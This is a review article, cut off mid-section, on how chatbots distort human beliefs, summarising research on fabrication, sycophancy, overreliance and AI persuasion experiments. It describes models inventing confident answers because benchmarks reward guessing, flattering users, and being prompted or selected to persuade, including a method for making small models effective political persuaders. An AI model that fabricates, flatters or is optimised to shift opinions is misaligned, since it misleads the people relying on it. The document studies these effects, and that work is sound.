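# How AI systems can distort human beliefs, and what this means for science communication and trust

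## How people come to believe what a machine tells them

A language model is an AI system trained on text to produce text, and it composes the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. People get facts, arguments, advice and wording from these systems. They often end up better informed, but sometimes they come to believe something the evidence does not support, or become more confident in a belief than the evidence allows. Psychologists had spent decades studying how people pick up false beliefs from each other before chatbots existed, and the early reasoning about language models draws heavily on that work.

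### Why language models fabricate

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text which words tend to follow which, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. Post-training then shapes how the model answers people. In one common method, human raters judge sample answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so training can reward a plausible invention more than an admission of ignorance. Raters also like answers that agree with them, which is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy.

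A fabrication, commonly called a "hallucination", is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues start their explanation with pretraining. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so the model has little basis for giving the right date if a person's birthday appeared in its training text once or never. It has still learned what a birthday looks like, so it can produce a plausible wrong one. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20%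 of birthdays wrong. They also show a more general relationship between a model's errors in generating text and its errors in judging whether statements are valid. If the model would misjudge 10% of statements, and wrong answers far outnumber right ones, then at least about 20% of what it generates will be errors. Both results hold even if the training text contains no errors.

Fabrication is not inevitable in a finished product, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would never fabricate. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training has not solved the problem because of how models are graded. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9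 = −0.8, and abstaining would score higher. The best models still had the problem when the same group returned to it in *Nature*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, again trace it to scoring that rewards unwarranted guesses.

How far better training could reduce fabrication is disputed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts a 2024 proof that no language model can avoid fabrication on every possible input with evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so answers given with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time. A model can therefore have usable information about its own uncertainty and still state an answer without qualification.

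### Distortion, persuasion and error

Belief distortion is a change in what a person believes, or in how sure they are, that the evidence does not support. "The evidence" here means all the evidence on the question, not just what the person has seen. Someone who picks up a wrong date from a chatbot that is usually right may have acted reasonably, but their belief is still distorted.

Persuasion is broader than distortion. A chatbot that persuades a user to drop the idea that vaccines cause autism has moved that user's belief towards the evidence. A large persuasive effect is therefore little evidence of distortion unless we also know which way people's beliefs moved and what the facts are.

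A model's error distorts a reader's beliefs only if the reader accepts it, so a fabricated birthday does no harm to someone who doubts it and looks it up. Accepting a model's answer or advice when it is wrong is called overreliance. A model can also distort beliefs without stating anything false, by presenting a one-sided selection of true facts or by moving someone from 60% to 95% sure of a claim that deserves 60%.

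### Kidd and Birhane's argument

The psychologist Celeste Kidd and the AI researcher Abeba Birhane made the best-known early case that language models would distort beliefs, in *How AI can distort human beliefs*, published in *Science* in June 2023. The article is a short argument with no new data, although a press release from Trinity College Dublin (2023) used the word "findings". Kidd and Birhane took results from the psychology of learning and asked what would follow if people treated a chatbot as they treat a knowledgeable person.

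People form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when the source appears confident and knowledgeable. This tendency appears in early childhood. In a 2001 experiment, children learned better from a speaker who claimed to know the subject than from one who did not. Human speakers also signal doubt by saying "I think", pausing, and correcting themselves, so listeners can discount what they say accordingly. Chatbot answers lacked these cues. People also readily see minds where there are none, as when viewers in a 1944 study read intentions into moving geometric shapes. For these reasons, Kidd and Birhane expected users to adopt a chatbot's claims faster, and with more certainty, than the claims deserved.

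Part of this argument describes the models of 2023. Kidd and Birhane wrote that models had "no uncertainty representations nor the ability to communicate their absence". The claim about representations was doubtful even then, given the calibration results, some of which date from 2022. The claim about communication no longer holds in general, because models can and do express uncertainty in words, though their training often discourages it. The argument still supports the prediction that people will believe a confidently worded answer more than a hedged one with the same content, whether or not the answer is correct.

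### Repetition

Kidd and Birhane next claim that the more often people meet a falsehood, the more firmly they believe it, even when it contradicts what they already know. They cite *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, a 2022 paper by Fazio, Pillai and Patel. The researchers texted American volunteers five trivia statements a day for 15 days, some true ("Kingston is the capital of Jamaica") and some false ("Lima is the capital of Chile"), and asked only how interesting each one was. The volunteers knew that some of the statements were false. On day 16, 435 of them rated how true each statement was, from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). They had seen each statement 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, including in that final survey.

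Belief rose with repeated exposure, fastest at the start, and it rose as much for false statements as for true ones. Seeing a statement sixteen times instead of once raised its rating by between 0.7 and 1 point, which is close to the 0.93 points by which volunteers rated true statements above false ones. The paper's text applies its coefficient of 0.25 to each unit of natural logarithm, which gives the lower figure, but the way the researchers coded the variable implies 0.25 for each doubling of exposure, which gives the higher one.

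Fazio and colleagues picked statements that few people know, so their experiment doesn't show that repetition increases belief even against prior knowledge. They cite earlier studies for that. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a direct test. People who accept climate science read a set of claims, spent 15 minutes on unrelated tasks, and then rated the truth of those claims along with new ones. Reading a claim typical of climate sceptics once before raised its rating by about 0.5 points on a six-point scale in the first experiment (47 people) and 0.6 in the second (110 people). The participants still rated the climate scientists' claims higher overall. Half of the sceptics' claims in the first experiment were correct, so the study tests repetition against people's attitudes more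 than against their knowledge.

*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) sets out the usual explanation, which is that a familiar statement is easier to process. In daily life, statements that are easy to process are often true, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth.

Repetition makes statements seem truer, but the effect per exposure is small for the material that worries people most, such as conspiracy claims. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an effect of 0.37 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out answers are) after correcting for the inflated results of small studies. For news headlines it was only 0.17. If participants had to judge whether a statement was true when they first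 saw it, the effect was 0.10, which is not clearly different from zero, though that protection seems to wear off after about two days. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) found that one repetition raised belief in conspiracy claims by just 0.08 points on a six-point scale.

Nobody in these experiments was talking to a language model, and the findings on text messages may not apply to all chatbot errors. Repetition makes a falsehood more believable when the falsehood stays the same. DeepSeek gave three different false birthdays, so a user who asked again would have had reason to be suspicious. The mechanism fits stable errors better, such as a misconception common in the training text or a stereotype that affects many answers. Kidd and Birhane expected exposure to such errors to grow as companies built models into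 search engines and phones, and as models' output entered the training text of later models. The prediction to test is that people who see the same false claim from a model many times will believe it more than people who see it once, including people who knew at the outset that it was false.

### Curiosity and the closed question

People tend to ask a chatbot when they are unsure, which Kidd and Birhane think is when people are most open to a new belief. Once the answer removes that uncertainty, they become less curious and give less weight to later evidence, so a wrong first answer becomes hard to correct.

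In a 2019 experiment, Wade and Kidd asked each participant 100 trivia questions and kept the data from 87 people. Participants guessed each answer, rated how close they thought they were and how curious they felt, and then saw the correct answer for five seconds. Later they took a surprise test. Curiosity correlated more strongly with how close people thought they were (0.23) than with how close they actually were, as judged by outside raters (0.09). A rise of one standard deviation in either curiosity or actual closeness was associated with roughly 30% higher odds of recalling the answer. Wade and Kidd call the boost from curiosity small.

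This is decent evidence that people learn somewhat better when they want to know the answer. It doesn't show whether they then treat the question as settled, because every answer in the experiment was correct and participants saw no contrary evidence afterwards.

Kidd and Birhane also cite *Certainty Is Primarily Determined by Past Performance During Concept Learning* (Martí, Mollica and colleagues, 2018), in which 552 people had to work out the meaning of an invented word, "daxxy", from examples of coloured shapes. After each example, participants learned whether they had answered correctly and rated how certain they were of the meaning. Their success over the last five examples accounted for 58% of the variation in certainty and predicted it better than measures of what an ideal learner could have concluded from the same examples. Certainty can thus come from a run of apparent success,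 and a run of useful chatbot answers might have the same effect. This study, too, did not try to change anyone's mind. The closest support for the closing step is Baer and Kidd's review *Learning with certainty in childhood*, which reports that learners keep their beliefs when they feel certain and look for more information when they feel uninformed.

The claim that people stop considering a question once they have an answer is the least secure part of the argument, and also the easiest to test by experiment. Researchers could give everyone the same wrong answer and the same sound evidence, in different orders. If the claim is right, people who got the wrong answer first should end up further from the truth than those who got the evidence first. Researchers can test separately whether correcting a false belief works at all.

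### How researchers measure a change of belief

In a typical experiment, people rate a claim from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), talk to a chatbot, and then rate the claim again. A control group does everything except the part under test, so they might chat with the same model about something unrelated. In better studies, people rate the claim a third time weeks later.

In a hypothetical experiment, four hundred people rate the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Half then talk to a chatbot that argues for the claim, and the other half discuss gardening with it.

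| Invented data: average rating, 0–100 | Before | Straight after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues for the claim | 40 | 54 | 47 |
| Chatbot talks about gardening | 40 | 43 | 42 |

The first group rose by 14 points, but the gardeners rose by 3 without hearing any argument, perhaps because reading the claim in the survey counts as a repetition. The effect of the argument is the difference, 14 − 3 = 11 percentage points (pp, a difference between two percentages or between two positions on a 0–100 scale). A month later it is 7 − 2 = 5 pp, a little under half as large. The 11 pp count as distortion because the claim is false, whereas the same shift toward a true and well-supported claim would have been an improvement.

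To compare this effect with those in studies that use other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD). If ratings before the chat had an SD of 25 points, an 11-point effect is 11 / 25 = 0.44 SD. The result depends on which SD they use. In the replication by Bowes and Fazio, belief in repeated trivia statements was 0.15 points higher than belief in new ones on the six-point scale, or about 0.16 when divided by the SD between participants. Bowes and Fazio report 0.26 because they divide by the SD of each person's difference between repeated and new statements, which is smaller.

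An average can also hide very different patterns. An average change of eleven points may mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in five moved by 55 points and the rest did not move, which would be far more worrying for a false medical claim. Participants may also report the change they think the experimenter wants. Analysts who choose their method after seeing the data can find effects that don't exist, so careful researchers preregister their studies, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Ye and colleagues had some concern about bias in 139 of their 182 studies, mostly because the studies were not preregistered, although those 139 did not report reliably larger effects than the rest.

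## Fluent answers and the failure to check them

People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they can rarely judge the answer from their own knowledge. They can check it elsewhere or judge it by how it reads. Since 2024, experiments have measured how well people judge answers by reading them, and how often they follow a wrong answer they were free to reject.

### What readers can tell from an answer

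In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compare a model's confidence in its answer with a reader's confidence in the same answer, as a way to measure how well readers judge answers. The preprint appeared in a journal in 2025.

The model's confidence is a number that users usually don't see. On a multiple-choice question, it is the probability the model gives to the letter it picks, relative to the other letters. On a short-answer question, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". The reader's confidence is a person's estimate, after reading the model's explanation, of the probability that the answer is right.

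For each kind of confidence, Steyvers and colleagues calculated two scores:

- **Calibration error** is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. The researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average those differences, weighting each by the size of its group. Zero is perfect.
- **Discrimination**, which they measure with a statistic called AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

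Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The model and a reader each use only two levels of confidence:

| Invented data | Confidence | Answers | Of which right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| Model | 40% | 50 | 15 |
| Reader | 90% | 80 | 50 |
| Reader | 60% | 20 | 10 |

The model's confidence matches its accuracy on its confident answers and is 10 points too high on the others, so its calibration error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. The reader gives 90% to a group in which only 62.5% are right, and 60% to a group in which half are right, so the reader's calibration error is 0.8 × 0.275 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.24. The calibration gap is the difference between the two errors, 0.19.

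The discrimination score compares each right answer with each wrong one, which makes 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. The model gives the right answer more confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs and ties in 750. Counting each tie as half, its score is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.81. The reader is more confident in the right answer in 500 pairs and ties in 1,600, for a score of (500 + 800) / 2,400 = 0.54. The discrimination gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.27.

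A person can score well on calibration and badly on discrimination. If a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, someone who gave every answer 60% would have a calibration error of zero, but they would believe the 40 wrong answers as firmly as the 60 right ones. Well-calibrated people know how much to trust a model overall, but they also need discrimination to avoid its particular mistakes.

In the real study, 301 American adults each judged 40 answers. Those who read the models' ordinary explanations produced these scores:

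| | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers overestimated how often the models were right, most clearly on the exam questions. This is probably partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. As a result, GPT-4o mini got 63% of the study's trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would look overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap, which was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models. The models had usable information about which of their answers were doubtful, but very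 little of it reached readers.

Knowing the subject didn't clearly help either. On the GPT-3.5 questions, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly scored 0.60 on discrimination and the rest scored 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Length, explanations and tone

If readers can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, their confidence must depend on other cues. One is length. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of three lengths, from a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" to a paragraph of around 100 words. Longer explanations made readers more confident. Readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) was 0.54 for the longest explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, so the extra text did not help them spot errors. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that post-training is partly responsible,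 since human raters prefer long and detailed explanations.

Readers responded to stated doubt, as Kidd and Birhane's argument assumes. "I am not sure" lowered their confidence a good deal. When the researchers counted only answers whose wording matched the model's confidence, readers were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and their discrimination scores rose to between 0.65 and 0.69.

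The effect of explanations, apart from their length, is less clear. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. People who saw only the answers accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. People who also read an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 74% of the right ones and 58% of the wrong ones.

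Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade without informing, but their results are more favourable to the explanations than that. The explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4, and the share of correct judgements rose from 54% to 58%. "False trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest (47%) among people who saw no explanation. Each group had about 25 people, and each acceptance rate is based on roughly 100 judgements, so a four-point difference is almost no evidence of a real effect. People accepted the smallest share of wrong answers (47%) when the explanation argued both for and against the answer, which is promising but needs a larger study.

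Another pattern in their data fits the idea that readers mistake a clear explanation for a correct one. Some participants saw the model's reasoning trace, the steps it writes out before answering. When they called the trace helpful, they judged 87% of the answers correct, though only about half were. But they may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, cite an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while source citations and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on the wrong ones. They interpret this to mean that a citation makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to check.

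A chatbot's conversational style can also affect whether people believe it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and received false information, written in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the more conversational version more credible, even when it claimed that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy.

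Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could check the answer. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to press a button that showed whether evidence backed the answer, some could press it if they wished, and the rest had neither. The icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, as nearly half of those with a choice did. People who chose to press it may have been suspicious already, so we can't credit the whole drop to the button. Because every answer was false, we also can't tell from the experiment whether a chatty style makes people worse at separating true from false or just makes them believe everything a little more.

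*The Decision to Verify* comes closer to answering that, because its chatbot was sometimes right. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, and showed each person a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. People with a warm, friendly chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than people with a neutral one.

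### How often people follow wrong advice

Believing an answer and acting on it are different things. Blanchard and colleagues separate being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it, and they note that people can doubt an answer and still use it. Most experiments measure only reliance, usually as an overreliance rate:

overreliance rate = wrong advice accepted / wrong advice given

The opposite mistake is to reject good advice:

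underreliance rate = right advice rejected / right advice given

If someone gets 20 wrong answers and 80 right ones from a chatbot, and accepts 12 of the wrong ones and rejects 8 of the right ones, their overreliance rate is 12 / 20 = 60% and their underreliance rate is 8 / 80 = 10%. Both rates are needed because a person who rejects every answer has an overreliance rate of zero but learns nothing from the chatbot.

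Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments and a small online replication, with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers in all. They used a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification each time.

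In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Another 238 could use the chatbot and opened it on just over half of the puzzles. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles where it had the right answer and 31.5% of those where it had the wrong one. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The overreliance rate of 80% overstates the harm, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without help. The 14-point drop in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, accounts for that, but it also averages in the puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. They opened it on 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If it had no effect on the others, consulting it lowered accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.53).

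People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone. Their confidence did not reliably fall when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The experiments recorded people's answers but not how hard they thought, so someone who read the justification carefully and was convinced would look the same in the data as someone who copied the answer without reading it.

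The third experiment tested whether people would do better with incentives and feedback. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without incentives or feedback, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. Because the same people received both the incentives and the feedback, the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the improvement.

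Incentives and feedback helped people resist more of the chatbot's wrong answers, but those answers still lowered their accuracy at least as much as they did in the group without incentives or feedback. The incentives and feedback also made people better at solving puzzles alone, raising their accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. When the chatbot was wrong, they solved 45.5%, 19 points below their accuracy alone. The drop in the other group was 12 points.

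The table below compares Shaw and Nave's puzzles with the exam problems that Palod and colleagues used. The puzzle rates cover only the times people consulted the chatbot.

| | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, first experiment | 80% | 7% |
| Puzzles, third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 80% | 12% |
| Puzzles, third experiment, incentives and feedback | 58% | 8% |
| Exam problems, answer only | 54% | 40% |
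| Exam problems, explanation for the answer | 58% | 26% |
| Exam problems, arguments for and against | 47% | 32% |

How often people accept wrong answers varies a lot between the tasks. The exam participants had to judge whether each answer was correct, which probably made them more suspicious than people trying to solve a puzzle. Time also matters. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people given 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 67% of its right ones.

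People in these experiments mostly had no other source to consult. Yazan and colleagues instead let participants open any website and recorded their visits with a browser extension, but participants still relied too much on the chatbot. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they had trusted chatbots beforehand and hardly on the answer itself. Some checked every answer, partly because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, and others never checked. People who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but people who searched the web did not.

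Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded how 77 people used their mouse and keyboard while they took a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot. The researchers had planted plausible falsehoods in the chatbot's answers. People who let more of the falsehoods into their final work tended to skip the task instructions and paste whole passages unedited. Some of them hesitated over a false claim, but checked it only by asking the same chatbot a follow-up question, and then accepted it.

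### Learning which adviser to trust

A single experiment with an unfamiliar chatbot may exaggerate the problem, because people might learn with practice which systems to trust and when. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two options, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. The researchers warned them that the adviser might be wrong. In most conditions the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned, right or wrong. Over the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the correct answer, an "unhelpful" one never did, and a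 "mixed" one did half the time. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the person's own answer. Jones and colleagues counted how many people switched to the adviser's answer.

| How people felt about their own answer | Feedback after each question | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
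| Sure, and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure, and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Sure, correct or not (experiment 4) | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. They followed the helpful adviser much more than the unhelpful one. But 61% still switched to the answer of an adviser that had been wrong all four times. That is well above the 40% or so that Jones and colleagues would expect if people this unsure of their answers were changing their minds by chance.

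The second experiment repeated the first with 128 different students and no feedback. By the fifth conversation, students trusted the adviser equally whether it had been helpful or unhelpful. They had still resisted some of the unhelpful adviser's false claims in the first four conversations. When the adviser disagreed with them, they switched to its side 83% of the time if it was helpful and 53% of the time if it was unhelpful. They also rated the helpful adviser as wrong less often.

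In the third and most demanding experiment, an adviser argued for a false answer when the 420 students already had the right one and were, on average, 95% sure of it. With feedback, the helpful adviser persuaded 67% of them and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Feedback therefore protected people from the bad adviser, but made them more likely to believe the helpful adviser when it was wrong. The helpful adviser talked 67% of people out of a correct belief when feedback had confirmed its first four answers, compared with 38% without that feedback. People had learned how often the adviser was right (calibration), but not how to tell when it was wrong (discrimination). An excellent chatbot that makes a rare mistake could mislead people in much the same way.

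In the third experiment, some participants got a one-line hint naming an answer as correct instead of a conversation. These hints persuaded 17% of people overall, compared with 42% for conversations. Feedback had a similar effect on hints and conversations. Helpful hints persuaded 25% of people who got feedback and unhelpful ones 6%, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback. Jones and colleagues suggest that people simply learn how well a source predicts the right answer, and that conversation makes a source more persuasive without building a special kind of trust.

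The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, with feedback throughout. Counting every conversation, people ended up on the model's side 83% of the time and on a human's side 65% of the time. The model persuaded 90% of people when it had a record of being helpful and 55% when its record was mixed. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, which is not a clear difference. Many of the human advisers didn't understand the answers they had to defend, and Jones and colleagues think their poor explanations may have cancelled out the benefit of being right.

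People also trusted the model from the start. In the first conversation where it disagreed with them, 83% switched to its view, and a good record afterwards raised that share only modestly, if at all. Their trust started high, fell when they saw proof of errors, and otherwise stayed the same.

### Why proof of errors is rare

In these experiments, participants saw the correct answer on a screen within seconds. Jones and colleagues give several reasons why people seldom get such quick feedback in everyday life. People ask about things they don't know, which makes it hard for them to notice a mistake. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A failed job application has many possible causes besides the chatbot's suggestions for the cover letter. And on questions about history, personal relationships or politics, people may never settle who was right.

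Without feedback, readers have to judge an answer's quality mainly from the answer itself. The discrimination scores of about 0.6 show how little they can tell from it, and its length and tone change their confidence without adding information. A person can use a chatbot every day for a year and still have no good estimate of how often it misleads them. Their growing familiarity with it may feel like evidence that it is reliable, even though nobody has checked its answers.

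Some features of the experiments probably make the problem look worse than it is in everyday use. Jones and colleagues told their models to deceive, whereas an ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake hasn't been told to defend it. Their participants earned nothing for being right and had little personal stake in questions about probability. The researchers measured beliefs straight after each conversation, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. People may learn less from five short conversations in one sitting than from months of use. But feedback in real life is usually later and vaguer than the researchers' verdicts, which would make learning harder.

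### When relying on a model is reasonable

A natural objection is that people should rely on a source that is usually right. Nobody checks every line of an encyclopaedia, and Shaw and Nave themselves say that deferring to a better system is not inherently irrational.

Their own data support this more than the phrase "cognitive surrender" suggests. The chatbot in the first experiment was wrong about half the time, which is far worse than most people would tolerate. Even so, people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles ((71.0 + 31.5) / 2), compared with 46% for people working alone. If people had behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's accuracy, having it would have helped on average as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

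Overruling a model can also make people's answers less accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases.

These results mean that a high overreliance rate is weak evidence that participants are foolish. Researchers make half of the advice wrong to observe enough mistakes. A participant who starts with the sensible belief that chatbots are mostly right will accept most of that advice and look gullible.

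But the objection holds only if people rely on a model because it is usually right, and the experiments suggest that this often isn't the reason. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, people followed an adviser that had always been wrong as readily as one that had always been right. Such reliance is reasonable if the model happens to be good, but users have no way of knowing whether it is, and relying on a bad model harms them.

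High average accuracy doesn't justify near-certainty about each answer either. Shaw and Nave's participants gained about 5 points of accuracy and 12 points of confidence from the chatbot. Someone can be right to use a model's answer as their best guess and still be much too sure of it. This overconfidence is belief distortion even when the answer is correct.

How much checking makes sense depends on the stakes. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always catches a mistake. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, checking is worthwhile whenever a mistake would cause more than 2 / 0.05 = 40 minutes of trouble. By this rule, most trivia isn't worth checking, but the dose of a medicine clearly is. If the model is wrong only 1% of the time, the threshold rises to 200 minutes. To apply the rule, users need a rough idea of the error rate for the kind of question they are asking. A chatbot that someone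 has found reliable on recipes and spelling may be much less reliable on drug interactions, where they have never seen its answers checked.

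## How chatbots persuade when they are told to

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the chatbot argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Political scientists have used the same kind of instruction in much larger experiments to find out how much chatbots can change people's opinions and what makes some more persuasive than others. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published the largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in *Science* in December 2025.

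Researchers ran three experiments in which British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political positions. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. Each person rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation with a model that had been told which side to argue for. People could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 percentage points toward the model's side, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

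The positions covered subjects such as immigration, healthcare and housing. Evidence can inform opinions on these subjects but rarely settles the disagreement, so a nine-point shift isn't belief distortion in itself. The study is useful here because it shows what changes people's opinions and the researchers checked the models' factual claims.

Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved them by 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.6. Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, although the GPT-4o figures here give 48%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, or between 3 and 4 points.

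### Size, training, prompts and personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues varied several features of the chatbots, to see how much each one added to the persuasive effect.

| Change to the chatbot | Added effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training by the developer (GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
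| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training open models on successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| A prompt asking for facts and evidence, instead of "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal data about the user | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when all else was equal. Among open models that the researchers trained in the same way, ten times more computing power increased persuasion by 1.8 percentage points. Among commercial models, which companies post-train in their own ways, size made no clear difference. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, yet their persuasiveness differed by more than the 3.2 percentage points that the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

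To train chatbots directly for persuasion, the researchers built a scoring model from 56,283 earlier conversations. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the scoring model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With this method, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Groups that could never afford to train a large model could therefore build an effective political chatbot.

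Personal data added little to chatbots' persuasiveness, although worries about political microtargeting have centred on it. Hackenburg and colleagues put people's initial ratings and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that came with personal details, and gave such details to the scoring model. None of these methods increased the persuasive effect by more than 1 percentage point. One likely reason is that people reveal a good deal about their views during a conversation, and the model can respond to that without a profile.

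Other experiments have produced more mixed results. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a 900-person study in which GPT-4, given personal information, had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human who had none. That comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much the information contributed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the reader raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones, so a persuader with poor data may do better with a generic one.

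### Information density

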